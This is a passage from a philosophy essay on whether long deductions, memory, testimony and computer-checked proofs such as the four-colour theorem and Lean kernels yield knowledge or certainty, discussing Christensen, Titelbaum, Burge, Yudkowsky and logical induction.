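If s and z are both 0.95, this is 0.90 after one step, 0.86 after two, 0.81 after three and 0.77 after four. Someone who requires 0.95 for knowledge therefore loses it after one step, although the value has fallen by only about 0.05. Roush calls this "closure enough", because a scientist can work out in advance how good the premise has to be. For example, s = 0.97 and z = 0.98 are enough to give 0.95 after one step.

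The condition is that if the conclusion were false, the person would be no worse at noticing that the premise is false. It isn't met when a zoo visitor sees a zebra and deduces that it isn't a cleverly disguised mule. The visitor would have noticed if the animal had been a giraffe, but not if it had been a disguised mule, so a single step takes them from a sensitive belief to one that isn't sensitive at all.

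Roush's formula doesn't apply directly to mathematical proofs. It makes little sense to ask what someone would believe if a theorem were false, since it couldn't be, and she uses sensitivity only for empirical knowledge. She also treats the risk of a reasoning error as another reason for caution about long deductions. But we can limit the risk of slips in the same way, by adding up the chances of error. With a doubt of 0.01 about the premise and a 0.0001 chance of a slip at each step, a reader who accepts a total risk of 0.05 can take 400 steps before checking the work or looking for other evidence.

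A more radical proposal is to say how well supported each part of the chain is, rather than ask whether the conclusion counts as knowledge. Larrauri Pertierra develops this view from Baron Reed's work in *Epistemic Closure Violation and Doxastic Modellability*. On this gradualist account, "knowledge" covers a range of standards, with certainty at the top. Someone can know that any five tickets in the lottery will lose but not that the first 500 will, because the two claims meet different standards. There is no paradox once we reject closure and stop expecting a conclusion to meet the same standard as its premises.

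A reader of a long proof might therefore have 0.99 confidence in an early lemma and 0.9 in the theorem, and could report both figures. This is more informative than saying that their knowledge ran out at step 96. The figures don't determine how much confidence is enough for knowledge, and Larrauri Pertierra concedes that any choice of standards may be arbitrary. But people who use a theorem can often choose a standard to suit their purpose. An engineer may need more confidence in it than someone deciding which research problem to try next.

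### Knowing without being certain

Infallibilists, who think that knowledge requires certainty, can answer all these paradoxes simply by denying that anyone knows a particular ticket will lose. The deduction then doesn't start from knowledge. But this view implies that people know very little, and that a reader who might have made a mistake doesn't know a theorem even if they followed its proof correctly.

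Fallibilists think that people can know things without conclusive justification. It is ordinary to say "I know it, but I'm not certain", and reasonable to say it about most theorems, although "I know it, but I may be wrong" sounds odd. Schechter's thinker relies only on one pass through an enormous deduction, whereas mathematicians check their results against examples, compare them with what experts expect and read important proofs more than once. Schechter adds that when mathematicians think they have a proof of something, there is usually a proof of it or of some related result. So his argument gives little reason to deny that they know well-tested theorems.

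Someone who was certain of the premises and of having made every step correctly could be certain of a conclusion a million steps away, because there would be no risk to add up. But someone who sees even a one-in-a-million chance of having slipped is no longer certain that the deduction is correct after a single step, though their knowledge can survive that doubt and many more like it. Whether a perfectly rational thinker would have any such doubts about logic is a separate question.

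## Should a rational thinker give logical truths probability 1?

The usual axioms of probability leave no room for doubt about logic. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* has three: no probability is negative, every logical truth has probability 1, and the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their separate probabilities if A and B are logically incompatible. If a rational person's credences obey these axioms, that person is certain of every logical truth they have a credence in, including those that nobody has proved. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. (A mathematical theorem counts as a logical truth in the form "if the axioms are true, so is the theorem".)

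Careful people don't give every logical truth probability 1, and they seem right not to. In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, Christensen (2007) imagines proving a fairly complex theorem of logic and checking the proof several times. He would be extremely confident, but he would not bet his house against a nickel that the proof is correct, because he has made mistakes balancing his chequebook. If the house is worth $400,000, the bet makes sense only if the chance of a mistake is below about one in eight million.

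### A logical truth at 0.99

Suppose someone gives a logical truth T credence 0.99, which leaves 0.01 for its being false. They also give credence 0.5 to a fair coin landing heads. Their credence that either T is false or the coin lands heads should then be 0.5, because T can't be false and so this is true exactly when the coin lands heads. But by the third axiom it should also be 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51, because "T is false" is logically incompatible with everything, including heads. Christensen uses an example like this to show that doubt about logic also disturbs credences in ordinary matters such as coin tosses.

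A bookmaker can exploit either answer. Suppose the person will buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if a claim is true, for $100 times their credence in the claim. If they choose 0.51 for the combined claim, the bookmaker sells them a ticket on it for $51 and buys a ticket on heads from them for $50. The two tickets pay out in the same cases, so the person loses $1 however the coin lands. If they choose 0.5, the bookmaker sells them a ticket on "T is false" for $1 and one on heads for $50, and buys a ticket on the combined claim from them for $50, so they again lose $1. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

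However, the loss is guaranteed only because T is true, which is what the person doubts. If T were false, their ticket on "T is false" would pay. A bookmaker no surer of T than they are could not know that the bets were safe. Ian Hacking drew on this point in 1967, and it considerably weakens the argument. The bets show that a credence of 0.99 does not match the logical facts, but it could still be a reasonable response to a hard proof.

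### Doubting a correct proof

Christensen's own argument starts from the claim M, that a mistake in his thinking has led him to believe T falsely. M implies that T is false, so if he gives M a credence of 0.01, his credence in T can be at most 0.99. Someone might reply that his proof of T also proves that M is false, so M should get a credence of 0.

To test this reply, Christensen imagines that he proves T after having coffee with a friend, his palms sweaty with excitement. A colleague then tells him that the friend has been putting a drug in people's coffee that makes 99% of them prone to errors in reasoning. Most of those affected notice only sweaty palms. Christensen may belong to the immune 1%, and his proof may be flawless, but it would clearly be irrational for him to stay certain of T. Yet according to the reply, he could dismiss the warning because he still has his proof. If the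 reply fails here, it also fails when the only grounds for doubt are a few old mistakes in a chequebook.

Even a perfect reasoner would not be free of such doubts, because never having made a mistake does not guarantee that the next step is right. Suppose a perfect reasoner had only moderate confidence in its ability to recognise theorems, but was certain of each of 10,000 theorems it had proved. It could then conclude that it had been right 10,000 times in a row. Christensen compares this to testing a car's fuel gauge against its own readings. A real test needs independent evidence. In an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, you do proofs in your head and find that they all lead to conclusions you already knew to be true on other grounds.

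Christensen concludes that three ideals conflict: credences should respect logic, beliefs about ordinary facts should fit the evidence, and a person's confidence in a conclusion should fit their view of how reliably they reached it. If he is certain of a logical truth T, he ignores the chance that he made a mistake, but if he is less than certain, he violates the laws of probability. He calls this Murphy's Law for epistemology, meaning that if something may have gone wrong with his thinking about T, his belief about T already falls short of some ideal. He still regards coherence as an ideal, but thinks other ideals can outweigh it, much as scientists sometimes accept a more complicated theory because it fits the data better.

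This seems right about the coffee, but it leaves a gap in the theory. The usual rule for learning from evidence never lowers a credence of 1, so Christensen can't use it to work out how much the news about the coffee should lower his confidence.

### Titelbaum's defence of certainty

Titelbaum (2015), in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, is more sympathetic to logical omniscience. He considers four objections, including that nobody can have beliefs about all of the infinitely many logical truths, and that some are too obscure for anyone to blame a person who fails to recognise them. He answers by limiting the requirement to logical truths that the person has some opinion about and that are sufficiently obvious to them. The weaker requirement avoids these objections, but it may leave out many hard theorems.

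He finds the other two objections more challenging. One is that rationality seems to concern how beliefs fit together, so there is no clear reason for it to dictate an attitude to any single statement. The other is that there is no clear reason to treat logic as special. The philosopher Daniel Garber thought that not knowing the smallest prime above a million was no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

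Titelbaum replies that we can't drop the requirement without losing others that we want. It would be odd to be more confident that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it. In general, people should be at least as confident of a statement as of anything that entails it. Every statement entails every logical truth, so nothing deserves more confidence than a logical truth. Taking for granted that Socrates is human, someone who gives only 0.99 to "if all humans are mortal, then Socrates is mortal" could give 0.60 to "all humans are mortal" and only 0.59 to "Socrates is mortal".

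This is a good reason to be certain of obvious logical truths. It is less persuasive for a hard theorem, because someone who gives an implication a 0.01 chance of being false can have a mismatch of at most 0.01 between the probabilities of the two statements, and is still unsure whether one implies the other.

Titelbaum's main thesis is that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves failures of rationality. He restricts it to questions that people can settle without empirical evidence. The central argument runs as follows:

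1. It is never rational to hold a belief while also believing that it is irrational to hold it in one's situation.
2. Suppose that rationality requires someone to believe A, but permits them to think that believing A is irrational.
3. If they think this and believe A, they violate the principle in line 1. If they think this and don't believe A, they lack a belief that rationality requires.
4. So rationality does not permit them to think it.

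To extend the result to other mistakes, Titelbaum considers the rule that people should believe trustworthy testimony. If a trustworthy source says that testimony should never be believed, anyone who follows the rule ends up with a belief they consider irrational. He therefore thinks such rules must make an exception for false claims about rationality.

In one example, Greg does a calculation correctly, and then a thousand expert mathematicians tell him that his figures imply the opposite. Titelbaum concludes from the thesis that it would be a rational mistake for Greg to give up his answer. Titelbaum admits that this feels preposterous, and suggests as a fallback that Greg may have no rationally flawless option. Christensen's *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* argues that there are good reasons to doubt principles like the one in line 1, on which the argument depends.

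Even if the argument succeeds, it does not require credence 1. It deals only with believing, disbelieving and suspending judgement, so Greg could keep his belief but hold it less firmly. Titelbaum is willing to say that the experts weaken Greg's justification. His view also does little to help people work out whether they are in Greg's position, since someone who had made a mistake in the calculation would feel just as entitled to stand firm. Titelbaum replies that a rule for people who reasoned correctly need not give them a way to tell whether they did. That is a fair defence of the rule, but people checking a proof want to know whether they reasoned correctly.

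### Schoenfield on treating the mind as an instrument

Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, uses a variant of Schechter's pilot example to show that Bayesians have trouble with doubts about one's own reasoning even when the conclusion is an ordinary fact. A cargo pilot starts with credence 0.5 that there is enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. The pilot studies the gauges, reasons correctly that they support this conclusion, and raises the credence to, say, 0.9. Ground control then reports that the pilot may have been short of oxygen, and that pilots in this condition judge such evidence no better than chance.

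Many philosophers think that the pilot's credence should go back to 0.5. But before take-off, a rational pilot would have assigned a probability of 0.9 to having enough fuel, given these gauge readings. What later happened in the pilot's brain would not change that figure, because it doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank. Under the usual rule for learning from evidence, the pilot should therefore ignore the warning.

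Bayesians have no such difficulty with a faulty instrument. Suppose a device reports "enough" or "not enough" and is right with probability r in either case. If the pilot starts at 0.5 and the device reports "enough", the new credence is

0.5r / (0.5r + 0.5(1 − r)) = r.

This is 0.9 for a device that is right 90% of the time and 0.5 for one no better than chance. One could treat the pilot's reasoning as a device too, with "the gauges support 'enough'" as its report.

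Schoenfield argues that this doesn't work. People who learn that a device is useless return to the credence they had before they used it, so the pilot must have started out undecided about what the gauges support. But someone undecided about that should give only 0.5 credence to there being enough fuel, given the readings. The readings by themselves then don't support "enough", and a pilot who understood this could not judge that they do. The problem arises because rationality is both the subject of the pilot's judgement and the standard for how the pilot should use that judgement.

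The standard Bayesian account avoids this problem, but Schoenfield calls it "internally conflicted". On that account, the pilot's views about what the gauges support were in place before take-off, so it is hard to see why faulty reasoning on the plane should make the pilot less confident in them.

She sketches a solution based on two kinds of credence. A person's instantaneous credence is the one they would report within a few seconds, and their reflective credence is the one they would reach after careful and unlimited thought. The pilot starts with no instantaneous view about the fuel and learns their reflective view by reasoning. Normally they would defer to that view as they would to an expert's, but the warning gives them a reason not to. The pilot is then uncertain about how far to trust the results of their reasoning, not about what rationality requires.

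This is a fairly natural description of someone who starts checking a proof with no opinion and then relies on their own result. But Schoenfield offers it as a model of what real people do, so it does not support Christensen's further claim that even a perfect reasoner should have such doubts.

### How many claims without an error?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argues that nobody should have credence 1 even in simple arithmetic. In *Infinite Certainty* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he supposes that 2 + 2 = 4 is always and exactly true, but argues that a person still can't be infinitely confident of it. Someone who is 99.99% confident should be able to make 10,000 independent statements, each as secure as this one, and be wrong about once on average. Yudkowsky thinks a person might manage this with statements as secure as 2 + 2 = 4, but not with statements like "53 is a prime number".

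Yudkowsky may be too pessimistic about 53. It is prime if 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it, and checking this twice takes a few seconds. People who had to produce 10,000 varied statements would make some mistakes just because they got tired and careless. But the test is more persuasive at higher levels of confidence. At one statement every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day, a million statements would take about a year. Yudkowsky says that a trillion would take a hundred lifetimes, but he seems to have miscalculated, because at the same pace they would take about 950,000 years, or some 12,000 lifetimes.

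No number of statements corresponds to credence 1, and *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* gives a separate argument against it. Yudkowsky measures confidence by the logarithm of the odds, so 0.9999 is 40 decibels, 0.99999 is 50, and 1 is infinitely far away. Each piece of evidence adds a finite amount, so no finite amount of evidence can raise a lower credence to 1. This is correct, but it does not refute logical omniscience, because the probability axioms give logical truths probability 1 from the start. Yudkowsky would like a probability theory without absolute certainty, and concedes that some standard theorems would need new derivations.

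The penalty for being wrong is a better argument against assigning probability 1. Nesov, Bloom and PeerInfinity, in *Absolute Certainty*, point to the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores people by the logarithm of the credence they gave to whatever turned out to be true. Raising a credence from 0.9999 to 1 improves the score by only about 0.0001 if the statement is true, but makes the loss infinite if it is false.

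A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Infinite Certainty* objected that probability theory depends on the law of non-contradiction, so we can't use probability to measure doubt about logic. Yudkowsky answers this kind of worry in the essay by quoting Rafal Smigrodski, who held that people can assign a probability below 1 to the mathematics behind Bayes' rule and still use the rule in practice.

This is a good answer, because people do rely on rules and tools that they think might be faulty, and using a rule sensibly requires confidence in it, not certainty. But the answer doesn't provide a theory of the doubt. If someone gives Bayes' rule a credence of 0.9999, the ordinary probability axioms can't describe their state of mind, because those axioms assign probability 1 to every theorem of probability.

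### Models of limited reasoners

Hacking proposed in 1967 that people should be required to respect a logical fact only once they know it. Someone who knows that A implies B should be at least as confident of B as of A, but someone who hasn't noticed the implication may be less confident of B. This makes it reasonable to doubt a theorem before finding a proof, but leaves open how strong the doubt should be.

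I. J. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950, and later wrote of "dynamic" probabilities, which can change through thinking alone. For example, a chess player who sees a strong reply to a move may revise their estimate of their chances of winning without receiving any new information about the board. Good's idea describes such changes well, but it does not by itself determine which ones are reasonable.

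*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a test for whether such a series of changing probabilities is reasonable. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. Each sentence of a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at its own prices with programs called traders. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process supplies more and more theorems. The time a trader takes to work out its trades can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

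A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

For example, suppose the reasoner always prices a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents as n grows. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells these shares gains 10 cents per share on average. By keeping its stakes small and waiting for earlier bets to be settled, the trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. To prevent this, the prices must approach 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits. Similarly, if two sentences can't both be true and a share in each is priced at 60 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The reasoner can't keep making this mistake, even with sentences that the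 deductive process has not yet settled.

The criterion is weaker than a ban on all Dutch books, because a reasoner may lose some money as long as no efficient trader can keep winning from it without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet the criterion, and that if a reasoner meets it, its probabilities become coherent in the limit. The probability of each theorem tends to 1, and the probability of a sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted does not tend to 0 or 1. But these guarantees concern the long run, so a reasoner could set absurd prices for the first million days and still meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues also call their algorithm impractical.

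Logical induction shows how someone can have sensible credences below 1 in logical truths before a proof arrives, but it does not cover Christensen's doubt about a proof that he has already checked. Once the deductive process has supplied a theorem, traders' gains and losses are calculated as if the theorem is true, so no trader can win a bet that the process made a mistake. The price of a share in the theorem may be $0.99 for a while, but a trader can profit by buying at that price, so the price has to approach $1.

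We could represent that doubt by giving the reasoner only the report "the checker accepted a proof of T" and letting it learn from experience how often such reports are right. The earlier calculations with Bayes' rule treated successful checks this way. Garber made a related proposal in 1983, in which people can be uncertain whether one statement implies another. Christensen objects that Garber's reasoners must still be certain of the simplest logical truths, even though a drug could cause mistakes in proving those too.

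He also worries that an approach like this gives no credit for reasoning well. Suppose that Cherry reasons flawlessly and Kelly blunders, but they reach the same conclusion and have the same evidence about their own reliability. If it only matters that each seems to have a proof, they should be equally confident, yet Cherry's confidence seems more rational than Kelly's. The worry matters less for a reader who relies on somebody else's checking, because that reader has only the checker's report to go on.

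## Does relying on memory or a computer turn proof into empirical evidence?

Philosophers call a justification a priori if its force does not depend on sense experience, and empirical if it does. Mathematical proof is the standard example of a priori justification. But anyone following a long proof relies on remembering its earlier steps, and someone who hasn't read the proof relies on a report that a person or a program accepted it. Only experience can show how reliable memories and reports are. So it is not obvious that a proof gives these people a different kind of knowledge than a laboratory measurement would.

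### Descartes on long deductions

A reader can take in the three lines about 4,314 in the first example at a glance, so there is nothing to remember. Longer deductions rely on memory. *Content Preservation* (Burge, 1993) starts from Descartes's remark that we can know the last link of a chain is connected to the first even if we don't see all the links at once and only remember going over them one after another.

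Descartes's remedy for unreliable memory was practice. His Rule Eleven advises a thinker who has deduced something from several simple propositions to run through them without interruption, consider how they are related, and try to take in as many as possible at once. Having less to remember reduces the errors a bad memory can cause. Mathematicians do something similar when they replace a lemma's proof with its statement, which is easier to keep in view. But they must then remember that they proved the lemma, so in a proof of 3,000 steps the technique reduces the reliance on memory without ending it.

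De Pierris (2005), in *Hume and Descartes on Skepticism with Regard to Demonstrative Reasoning*, calls this worry about memory an ordinary doubt. Ordinary doubts concern slips, and they assume that our faculties are good enough for practice and tests to improve them. A radical doubt drops this assumption. Descartes raised one in the *Meditations* when he supposed that a powerful deceiver might make him go wrong every time he added two and three. Repeating the sum would not help, because the deceiver could interfere with that too. Descartes later seems to have exempted whatever the mind sees clearly in a single act, and to have guaranteed long demonstrations with a proof that God exists and does not deceive. Critics complained that this was circular.

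According to De Pierris, Hume reached a radical doubt without supposing a deceiver. Drawing a conclusion is an event that takes time and has causes, so whether someone applied a rule correctly on a particular occasion is a question of fact. The evidence about it, such as rereading, agreement and past success, is empirical. This is right, but it makes the reader's justification for the *theorem* empirical only if "I applied the rules correctly" is one of their grounds for believing it.

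### Is "I checked this correctly" a premise?

Suppose a careful reader adds a third premise to the argument about 4,314: "I have checked correctly that the conclusion follows from the two premises." This premise is about a person, and it is unnecessary because the other two already imply the conclusion. If it were necessary, the reader would also have to check that the conclusion follows from all three premises, and then add a fourth premise saying so.

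Lewis Carroll made the general point in 1895 in a dialogue, *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*. Achilles has two premises and a conclusion from Euclid:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third length.
- (Z) So those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet (C), "if A and B are true, Z must be true". When Achilles asks him to accept C, he agrees to do so if Achilles writes it down. The Tortoise then asks why he must accept Z. Achilles answers that Z follows from A, B and C, and the Tortoise treats this as one more statement to add to the list. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has counted 1,001 steps and expects several million more.

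In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles," Achilles makes his mistake when he first asks the Tortoise to accept C, the statement that the premises imply the conclusion. A rule of inference is something to follow. Adding it as a premise only gives the reasoner another statement to reason from, and someone can accept any number of premises without drawing a conclusion. "I checked this correctly" is a claim about a person and C is a claim about logic, but accepting either one is no substitute for drawing the conclusion.

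How confident a reader should be in the theorem still depends on how reliably they check the proof. But they can take their reliability into account without making it part of the proof.

### Justifying deduction by deduction

Haack (1976), in *The Justification of Deduction*, argues that trying to prove the rules of deduction reliable runs into the same problem as justifying induction, the practice of inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones. Arguing that induction will keep working because it has worked so far already relies on induction.

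The usual justification of modus ponens starts from the truth table for "if", on which "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Suppose that "A" and "if A then B" are both true. According to the table, if they are both true, B is true. Concluding from this that B is true is itself an application of modus ponens.

Haack shows how little such a circle proves by constructing one for a bad rule, which she calls modus morons: from "B" and "if A then B", infer "A". This is the rule that took a tired reader from wet grass to rain. Her justification of it runs roughly as follows:

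1. Suppose that "if A then B" is true and that B is true.
2. Then this conditional, call it S, is true: if "if A then B" is true, B is true.
3. By the truth table, if A is true, then S is true.
4. So A is true.

Lines 2 and 3 are correct. Line 4 follows from them only by modus morons, the rule the argument is meant to justify, but the justification of modus ponens also relied on modus ponens.

Michael Dummett held in 1973 that a justification of deduction needs only to explain why it works, since nobody needs persuading that it does. Haack later replied that if this were enough, any belief that everyone already held would be justified. Sascha Bloch, Martin Pleitz and two colleagues answer her challenge in *Deviant Rules* with methods from natural deduction, a style of logic that pairs rules for using a word such as "if" with rules for introducing it. People may assert "if A then B" once they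 have derived B from the assumption A. Given A, modus ponens then yields only B, which that derivation would have yielded anyway, whereas modus morons infers A from B, although nobody has derived A. In her response, *The Grounds of Logic*, Haack says she never imagined modus morons was a good rule.

The difference is a good reason to prefer modus ponens, but anyone who follows the explanation is already making inferences. Huber (2017), in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, proposes justifying deduction inductively, relative to a particular end. That may avoid Haack's circle, but it still requires reasoning, so people have to make some inferences before they have any proof that their inferences are reliable.

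This does not allow them to ignore evidence that something has gone wrong. Christensen did not have to show that he was sober before he proved his theorem, but once his colleague told him about the drugged coffee, he could not rely on his reasoning as he had before. Before that, he had what Burge calls an entitlement, which is a right to rely on something, such as perception, memory or reasoning, without being able to give reasons for relying on it. The right holds only if other things are equal. As *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) points out, Burge thinks that empirical evidence can defeat even an a priori justification.

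### What memory preserves

Burge uses this idea to defend the a priori status of long proofs. People following a proof normally remember a lemma itself and use it, which Burge calls purely preservative memory. As Malmgren (2006) summarizes it in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, such memory keeps a belief available with its original justification and adds nothing to that justification. People don't normally argue, "I remember proving this lemma, and my memory is good, so the lemma is probably true." That argument has premises about the past and is plainly empirical. Burge argues that if the mere possibility of forgetting meant a proof needed premises about memory, all reasoning would need them, because all reasoning takes time. Those premises would not help, since the reasoner would have to remember them as well.

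David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith raise two objections in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (1997). In the first, Annie remembers Pythagoras's theorem but not how she learned it. If remembering it is enough to make her belief a priori, then her belief that George Washington was president is a priori too, since she remembers that in the same way. Burge could reply that a remembered belief is a priori only if she originally proved it rather than taking somebody's word for it. But then two people with the same memories and the same reasons could differ in whether their justification is a priori, because of an event twenty years ago that neither remembers. Christensen and Kornblith expect many philosophers to dislike this. The result seems tolerable if memory preserves justification, since what it preserves must depend on the justification the person originally had.

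Christensen and Kornblith's second objection is that people partly reconstruct what they remember, with the help of their other beliefs. In their example, Sam once had good reasons to believe that the Vikings reached America before Columbus. He has forgotten those reasons, and remembers the fact only because it fits with a crackpot book that credits the Vikings with inventing the light bulb. They judge that his belief is no longer justified, although the book doesn't mention the Vikings reaching America. If they are right, a mathematician who remembers a lemma because it fits what colleagues say about the subject may have a partly empirical justification for it. They admit that nobody knows how often this happens in mathematics.

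A reader who ticks each step on paper, instead of remembering which steps they have checked, would make fewer mistakes. But they would then rely on seeing the ticks, which are their own earlier reports that they checked those steps.

Burge's own view of defeat also limits his defence. Malmgren describes a case in which professor X tells her a theorem he has just proved and professor Y warns her that X is unreliable. She later catches Y spreading lies about X. She regains her knowledge of the theorem, but only with the help of empirical evidence about Y. A reader who has just finished 3,000 steps has a similar reason for doubt, because they know roughly how often they slip. If this knowledge makes it unreasonable to trust a single reading, they will need a second reading or a colleague's agreement to restore their confidence, and that is empirical support. So a short proof can give a reader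 a priori knowledge even though they use memory, but knowledge from a very long proof is usually at least partly empirical.

### The four-colour proof as an experiment

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, for which Kempe's proof had failed. Secco and Pereira (2017) describe the strategy in *Proofs Versus Experiments*. Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered a smallest such map. They listed arrangements of countries, at least one of which must occur in any such smallest map, and showed that each arrangement is reducible, meaning roughly that a map containing it can't be a smallest one that needs five colours. So no map needs five colours.

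Kempe's attempted proof used four cases, but Appel and Haken's needed more than a thousand. Each case is an arrangement of countries surrounded by a ring of others. There are 531,444 ways to colour a ring of 12 countries with four colours so that neighbours differ, or about 22,000 if we ignore swaps of colour names. The computer took over 1,000 hours, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*. Appel and Haken wrote that nobody can check the proof without a computer. Appel recalled that at an early talk, listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct.

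In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour theorem was the first in mathematics that people knew empirically. In Secco and Pereira's reconstruction, he held that proofs are traditionally convincing, surveyable and formalisable. The proof of this theorem was convincing, and someone could in principle formalise it, but no mathematician could survey it. People relied instead on a computer run, which they trusted because of what they knew about the machine. Tymoczko concluded that mathematics now used experiments and was open to the same kind of error.

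Secco and Pereira object that he uses "survey" in two ways, sometimes for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for going through every step. Descartes already knew that long deductions can't be taken in at a glance. Secco and Pereira borrow a distinction from O. Bradley Bassler between local surveyability, which concerns the individual steps, and global surveyability, which concerns why those steps are enough to prove the theorem. People can understand why a list of reducible arrangements would prove the four-colour theorem, and what the program does to each arrangement, even though they can't repeat all the program's computations.

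"Experiment" also seems the wrong word for a computer run. Shelley Stillwell, drawing on Wittgenstein, pointed out that an experiment can be repeated with a different result, whereas a repetition of a proof has to include its result. If two runs of a correct program on the same input disagree, at least one machine has malfunctioned, and whether the arrangement is reducible has not changed. The run gives empirical evidence about something that could not have been otherwise. Saul Kripke had already allowed that people can know some necessary truths empirically, and mentioned the use of computers in mathematics in that connection.

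Stuart Shanker went further than Tymoczko and denied that Appel and Haken had proved a theorem. DeMillo and Lipton's complaint about unreadable AI proofs in 2026 is similar. Paul Teller's reply to Tymoczko also applies to this more extreme view. A mathematician's argument is still a proof even if a particular reader finds it too hard. Likewise, if a computer uses the same methods of proof as people do, it produces a proof in the old sense, and our inability to follow it affects only how we verify it.

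Carroll's regress shows why Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker were wrong to think that relying on a computer introduced nothing new. They argued that people who calculate by hand also rely on the empirical belief that they made no arithmetical errors. But when I multiply two numbers myself, I go from one line to the next, and "I made no errors" is not one of the lines. My reliability is only a condition for having good grounds. When I read the product off a screen, I haven't taken those steps, and I have to mention the machine if someone asks why I believe the answer, so its reliability is part of my grounds.

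### A proof that nobody has read

In 1993 Burge extended his account from memory to what other people tell us, and in 1998 to computer proofs. He argued that a speaker can pass on a justification much as memory does. The hearer must perceive the words, but on this view perception only makes the message available and isn't part of the justification for believing it. If a mathematician knows a theorem a priori and tells a friend, the friend can know it a priori too.

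Christensen and Kornblith test whether a perception is part of the justification for a belief by supposing that the perception was a hallucination. Someone who works out a proof with the help of a diagram and later learns that there was no diagram still has the proof. But if Ben believes that there is a stop sign on the corner because Mary told him, and then learns that he only imagined her telling him, he loses his reason to believe it. He may not have consciously reasoned from her words to the stop sign, but people also read the time from a clock without conscious reasoning, and nobody thinks they know the time a priori.

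The same is true of a computer's report. Suppose one program produces a derivation of ten million lines and another accepts it. If a mathematician sees only the word "accepted" and then learns that the screen was faulty, she has no reason left to believe the theorem, so seeing the word was part of her justification. Burge once claimed that testimony can provide purely a priori knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* reports that he came to regard this claim as a large mistake and has held since 2013 that knowledge from testimony is always at least minimally empirical, because the hearer has to perceive the words.

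A proof that nobody has read raises a further problem for the idea of preservation. When a student learns a theorem from a teacher, the justification may trace back to someone who worked through the proof. If nobody has worked through it, the machine may have no justification to pass on. A simple checker that compares strings of symbols hardly has a justification of its own, since Burge requires someone justified by an inference to understand why it preserves truth. An entitlement requires less, but it still belongs to a believer. It is harder to say whether an AI model that explains its own proof has a justification, but even if it does, its readers still have to perceive what it tells them.

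Tymoczko was right that people know computer-proved theorems only empirically, but wrong to infer that mathematics becomes less certain. Dag Prawitz accepted that people knew the four-colour theorem only empirically, and added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. A reader who slips independently once in 1,000 steps has only about an even chance of getting through 700 without a mistake. If only one in 1,000 of the proofs a program accepts is wrong, someone who relies on its report should have credence of at least 0.999 in the theorem. If such a program accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, someone who believed the hypothesis for that reason would have better grounds than the reader of the 700 steps, though they might have no idea why it is true.

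In *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy recommended making the four-colour proof more convincing by using computers more. He wanted a single run of a program, together with a proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs "yes". A proof-checking program could check that proof. People would then rely on a checker they could also test on other proofs, rather than on a large, specialised program, but they would still need evidence that the checker works.

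## Does checking by computer restore certainty?

Checking a proof by computer does not restore certainty if certainty means justification that leaves no room for error. Programs that check proofs have bugs, and in 2026 people used AI to find quite a few of them. But someone who relies on such a program has to trust the same things however long the proof is. How much confidence the check deserves depends on what those things are, and on whether whoever wrote the proof was trying to get the mathematics right or only to get the program to accept it.

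### How a kernel checks a proof

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq treat a statement as a type. In programming, a type tells the computer what kind of data something is, such as a number or a list. In Lean, a proof is also data, and its type is the statement it proves. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. This correspondence between logic and programming is called Curry-Howard, and most proof assistants rely on it, according to *microlean macrolean*. Isabelle instead represents statements as formulas, and any part of the program can produce a theorem only by calling one of the kernel's basic rules.

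The argument that 4,314 is even makes a very short Lean proof:

```
example (h1 : ∀ n : Nat, 6 ∣ n → 2 ∣ n) (h2 : 6 ∣ 4314) : 2 ∣ 4314 :=
  h1 4314 h2
```

Here "6 ∣ n" means that 6 divides n. The first line gives the two premises, named h1 and h2, and then the conclusion. The second line is the whole proof. The kernel works out its type:

1. h1 is a function. Give it a number n and a proof that 6 divides n, and it returns a proof that 2 divides n.
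2. The proof gives it the number 4314, so it now needs a proof that 6 divides 4,314.
3. The proof gives it h2. The kernel compares the type of h2 with the type it needs, and they match.
4. The result therefore has the type "2 divides 4,314". This is the stated conclusion, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If h2 had been about 4,315, the comparison in line 3 would have failed and the kernel would have rejected the proof. Lines 3 and 4 apply modus ponens. The kernel follows this rule without needing it as a premise, so Carroll's regress doesn't arise.

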